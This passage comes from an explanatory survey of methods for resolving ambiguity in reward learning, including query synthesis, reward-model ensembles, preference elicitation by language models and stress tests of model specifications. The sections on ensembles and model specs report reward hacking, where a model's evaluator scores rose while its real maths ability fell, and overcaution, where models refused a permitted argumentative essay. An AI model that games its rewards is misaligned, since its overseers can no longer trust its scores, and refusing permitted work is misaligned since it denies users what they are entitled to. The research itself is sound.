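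### Plausible queries and informative ones

Suppose a robot's recordings always show a parcel on a red mat, and the user may want the robot to go to either the parcel or the mat. Half of the reward models follow the parcel and half follow the mat. They agree about a scene with the parcel on the mat, so J_u is 0. For a robot that has reached a parcel lying beside the mat, J_u is 0.69. The search prefers this decorrelated scene if

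0.69 > λ × log [p(ordinary scene) / p(decorrelated scene)]

If the generative model makes the ordinary scene 1,000 times as probable as the decorrelated one, λ has to be below about 0.10, and if the ratio is a million, below 0.05. If the decorrelated scene has probability zero, no positive λ is small enough.

The plausibility term is meant to exclude nonsense, but it also penalizes a scene just for breaking the correlation. Setting λ to zero removes the penalty, but the generator must still be able to produce the scene. Reddy and colleagues also warn that the results can be incomprehensible to the user.

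The best setting differed between their tasks. An intermediate λ worked best for digits. In the navigation task, the agent succeeded only with λ = 0, as the researchers had intended. The racing game worked best with the strictest setting, in which every state had to follow from the dynamics model's predictions. Its queries also had to start from a real recorded state, which made them easier to understand but meant that they started with whatever correlation that state contained.

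The outcome then depends on whether random behaviour ever separated the concept from the proxy. If the robot sometimes knocked the parcel off the mat, the dynamics model could learn how this happens, and the search could choose actions that repeat it. If the parcel never moved, like the coin in CoinRun, the generator's training data would contain no example of the two apart. Unless the generator could still produce them separately, every query would show them together, and the user's labels would fit both goals. The user might then see only correct predictions and stop before resolving the ambiguity.

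### Real people in a three-dimensional world

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to collect apples without falling off the edge of an arena. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours in total exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. One contractor then spent 10 hours watching generated clips and drawing a curve for each to show how good the behaviour was at every moment.

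The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events during training, and contractors' mistakes caused all of those that did occur.

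The researchers also removed every recording that contained a fall, then retrained the dynamics model and collected new ratings. The agent's safety didn't change significantly. Contractors had instructions to give negative ratings near the edge, so the reward model could learn to avoid falls without an example of one.

An imperfect correlation offers a similar opportunity. If the parcel sometimes lies near the edge of the mat, the generator may be able to show it partly off the mat, and a person's ratings of such scenes could still indicate which object matters. But Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers come without warning. For example, a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go.

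Their results also show why random sampling can waste a person's time. Only about 10 of the first 500 generated clips showed the agent eating an apple. When the contractor used simple labels instead of curves, the reward model had too few positive examples to learn from, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple.

### What one answer is worth

Suppose a person wants to sort pictures either by shape or by colour, and both goals are equally likely. Identifying the goal takes one bit of information. The expected information from an answer is

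I = H(answer) − H(answer | goal)

where H is the entropy in bits, a measure of uncertainty. If the training data consist of red squares and blue circles, a query can ask which group a new picture belongs with.

Asking about another red square provides no information, because the answer is the same under both goals. For a blue square, the answer is "red squares" under one goal and "blue circles" under the other. The two answers are equally likely beforehand, so a reliable answer provides one bit of information. If people answer wrongly 5% of the time, the query provides only 0.71 bits. If one goal already has a probability of 90%, even a reliable answer provides only 0.47 bits, because there is less uncertainty to remove.

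Suppose the generator produces a decorrelated example with probability q each time, and the person labels whatever the picture actually shows. Until the first success, each query provides q bits on average, and the first success takes 1/q queries on average. An ordinary diffusion model succeeds on unseen coloured digits at a rate of about q = 0.33, so it would need about three queries on average. The chance of at least one success is 86% after five queries and 98% after ten. If q = 0, the queries never reveal which goal the person means.

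This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but the generator may never draw some combinations. A failed request can still provide one bit of information, for example if the user asks for a blue square and gets a red circle.

### Labels from the prompt and labels from the picture

A failure does more damage when nobody checks the picture and the prompt is used as its label. Suppose the training set has 500 red squares labelled "yes" and 500 blue circles labelled "no", and the intended concept is "square". Someone adds 100 pictures made with the prompt "blue square". With q = 0.33, 33 of them show blue squares. Assume the other 67 show blue circles, the familiar shape for that colour.

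A person who looks at the pictures labels the squares "yes" and the circles "no". If the label comes from the prompt instead, all 100 pictures get the label "yes", so each failure is labeled wrongly. The table shows how many mistakes each of three possible rules would make on the combined training set.

| Rule for answering "yes" | Person's labels, q = 0.33 | Prompt's labels, q = 0.33 | Person's labels, q = 0 | Prompt's labels, q = 0 |
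|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is a square | 0 | 67 | 0 | 100 |
| It is red | 33 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| It is red or looks generated | 67 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

If a person labels the generated pictures and some requests succeed, only the intended rule fits perfectly. If every request fails, the person's labels do no harm, but the original ambiguity remains. If the labels come from the prompt instead, every generated picture has the same label, so in both cases the rule that fits perfectly is one nobody wants.

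Someone who can write the prompt "blue square" can also ask in words, "Does a blue square belong with the red squares or with the blue circles?" The answer provides the same bit of information without a generator. Pictures are more useful when people can't describe the boundary of a concept until they see examples, or when a learner needs the pictures as training data.

### Proxies that nobody has named

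A prompt can break only a correlation that somebody has thought of. A person who asks for squares in different colours won't discover that all the training squares were also slightly larger than the circles.

Disagreement among reward models can reveal such a proxy even if nobody has named it. If some models rely on size and others on shape, a search for disagreement should favour large circles and small squares. DiffDiv relied on the same principle. But if all the reward models rely on size, they agree about large circles, so the search won't favour those examples.

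Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of this limit for models that judge answers. They write the score from judge j as the true quality Q plus an error e_j. Adding any quantity h to Q and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores, and the disagreement between them, unchanged. The scores therefore can't show whether a bonus for long answers is part of the true quality or an error that every judge shares. Finding out requires outside evidence, such as a person's label, or a further assumption.

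They also calculate how disagreement changes as errors become more alike. Suppose there are J judges, each with error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ. If the judges' scores are on the same scale, then

variance of the average error = σ² [1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J]

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

For ten judges with uncorrelated errors, the variance of the average error is 0.10σ² and the disagreement is 0.90σ². At a correlation of 0.9, the variance rises to 0.91σ² and the disagreement falls to 0.09σ². The judges then agree much more, although their average is much less accurate.

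Reward models trained on the same data often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models generalized better when their members used different random seeds in pretraining, rather than only in fine-tuning. But all the members of these ensembles still shared some errors, which the language models they scored could exploit. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against several evaluators first got better at school maths problems and then got worse, while its scores from the evaluators kept rising.

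Disagreement can be a poor guide even when the errors differ. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random.

ReQueST's other acquisition functions don't depend on disagreement between reward models. A search for novelty could produce a parcel beside the mat even if every reward model based its predictions on the mat. A search for high predicted reward could show the robot driving to an empty mat, but only by accident, because removing the parcel wouldn't raise the predicted reward.

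For text, software can suggest names for hidden proxies. *RewardExplainer* takes the properties it checks from proposed explanations for why one answer scored higher than another. A prompt can then vary such a property, but a person still has to decide whether it is a proxy or part of what they wanted.

### Questions that language models write

ReQueST uses formulas to search for queries, but a language model can also write them directly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. In their example, a person who enjoys articles about tennis may follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and a few liked articles might not show which.

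GPT-4 questioned people in three ways: with invented examples to label, with yes-or-no questions and with open-ended questions. It then predicted each person's answers to new cases. The topics were which articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. The 388 participants, some of whom tried older methods for comparison, had five minutes each.

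The three kinds of question led to better predictions than people's written descriptions of their preferences in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded speed. The yes-or-no questions did better than the descriptions in every setting, although the difference for the moral topic could be due to chance. For articles, GATE also clearly beat asking people to label existing articles, whether a program chose them at random or for variety. Participants generally found GATE no more demanding than writing a description.

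One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The written rule described the usual cases, and it took an example outside them to show what else the participant would accept. Li and colleagues suggest that such mismatches may explain why predictions about email addresses were slightly worse with written descriptions than with no information at all, though the difference could also be noise.

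A free-form answer can provide more information than a yes or no. GPT-4 asked one participant about a person who steals bread from a large corporation because they can't feed their family. The participant accepted this, but added that stealing to get back at the corporation, a motive the question hadn't mentioned, would be a problem.

Li and colleagues simply prompted GPT-4 to ask informative questions. They suggest that future work add an explicit measure of uncertainty or disagreement, like the one in ReQueST. Without such a measure, the questions depend on which ambiguities the language model happens to detect.

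Later systems train a language model to ask questions or give it a procedure for asking them. *STaR-GATE* (2024) trains one language model to question another that plays a person with hidden preferences. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), a language model receives a set of household scenarios without the correct answers. It questions the user up to a fixed message limit, stops early if it has learned enough, and then writes general rules based on the answers.

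Training a model on simulated people costs little, but it may teach the model to resolve the wrong ambiguities. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 imitated people's choices of articles and email addresses well, but not their moral judgments.

### Scenarios in which stated values conflict

Developers of language models face the same ambiguity when they write a *model specification*, a document that sets out how their models should behave. Most requests don't show which of two principles takes priority, because a good answer satisfies both. A request that forces a choice between them works like a decorrelated example.

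In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated such requests by drawing 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values and having language models write a request that put each pair in conflict. They also made versions in which the user already leaned toward one of the values. In one scenario, a user wants a paragraph that promises the board a 50% saving from moving to the cloud, with no caveats. A model can't follow this instruction exactly and also give the company sound advice.

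After removing refusals and incomplete attempts, the researchers had more than 410,000 scenarios. Twelve models answered them, and another model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. The researchers measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the models' scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 scenarios.

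Zhang and colleagues then used language models to judge whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's published specification. The judges found a violation or an unclear case in all five answers in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios and in 5.1% of scenarios that strongly divided the OpenAI models. When very different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules themselves may conflict. However, any two judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time.

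Like reward model ensembles, the method can miss errors that all the models share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues considered a breach of the specification's rules about presenting different views. Because the models agreed, a search for disagreement would have missed this case. Scenarios about serious dangers are also underrepresented because the generators refused to write many of them.

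Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, examine the text of the specification directly, so their method doesn't depend on disagreement. Their system, VeriSpec, split OpenAI's document into 405 rules, grouped related ones and had a language model look for conflicts. To report a conflict, the language model had to describe a concrete situation in which no answer could satisfy both rules. For example, one rule is that a model shouldn't change parts of a text that the user didn't ask it to change, and another is that code should run. If a user asks a model only to add comments to code that contains a syntax error, the model can't obey both.

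VeriSpec reported 13 conflicts, and the researchers confirmed five by hand. OpenAI responded positively and began internal discussions. The situations VeriSpec describes are disambiguating queries for the specification's writers, who can say which rule they meant to take priority. But this approach finds only conflicts between written rules, so it can't reveal a proxy that models learned in training if the specification doesn't mention it.

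*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses real conversations instead of invented ones to find ambiguity in written definitions. Language models from different companies apply the same definitions to these conversations, and their disagreements show which passages in the definitions need revision. The study uses several companies' models because models from one family share biases and could agree even when a definition is unclear.

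### Selecting or collecting real examples

If real decorrelated examples exist, selecting them avoids failed requests to a generator. Tamkin and colleagues tested this with a model that had to decide whether unedited photographs contained a person. In training, 90% of the pictures with people also contained a building, and 90% of those without people contained a tree. Choosing the pictures that a pretrained model was least sure about matched the final accuracy of random selection with 1.6 times fewer labels. In another experiment, with birds and backgrounds, the advantage over random selection grew as the correlation became stronger, up to 95%.

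Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage can't keep growing all the way to 100%, because a model can't select examples that don't exist. Selection also matched chance or did worse on tissue samples and satellite images, which differ greatly from the pictures used in pretraining.

Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues improve the selection of examples to label by using records of where each one came from, such as the hospital or region. Their method averages the model's uncertainty over each source and requests more labels from the sources where the average is highest. A source with an unusual pattern tends to stand out even when a single picture from it doesn't, so nobody has to name the proxy.

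In a test with coloured digits, 10% of the pictures reversed the usual link between colour and label, and all of these came from one of four sources. The best version of the method needed 67 labels to reach 60% accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, compared with 257 when taking equal numbers from every source. On real tissue images from five hospitals, the method needed 66 labels to reach 90% accuracy on the hospital with the lowest accuracy, while the best existing method needed 322. The advantage shrank when the sources were more mixed, and it would disappear if every source had the same correlation.

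When no source contains the missing combination, someone can create a real example. Moving a parcel off a mat and photographing it takes a minute. The photograph certainly shows what the user needs, and it has no traces of a generator for a classifier to exploit. But the photographer, like someone writing a prompt, has to know which two things to separate.

A generator is more useful when real examples would be dangerous, slow or expensive to create. But it also needs data of its own, and Rahtz and colleagues needed 16 times as many hours to train their dynamics model as to collect the ratings. Reddy and colleagues point out, however, that the same generative model can be reused for many later tasks. Generated and real examples can also be combined. A rough generated picture of the parcel beside the mat may be enough to show that the goal is ambiguous, and someone can then set up the real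 scene to collect examples for training.
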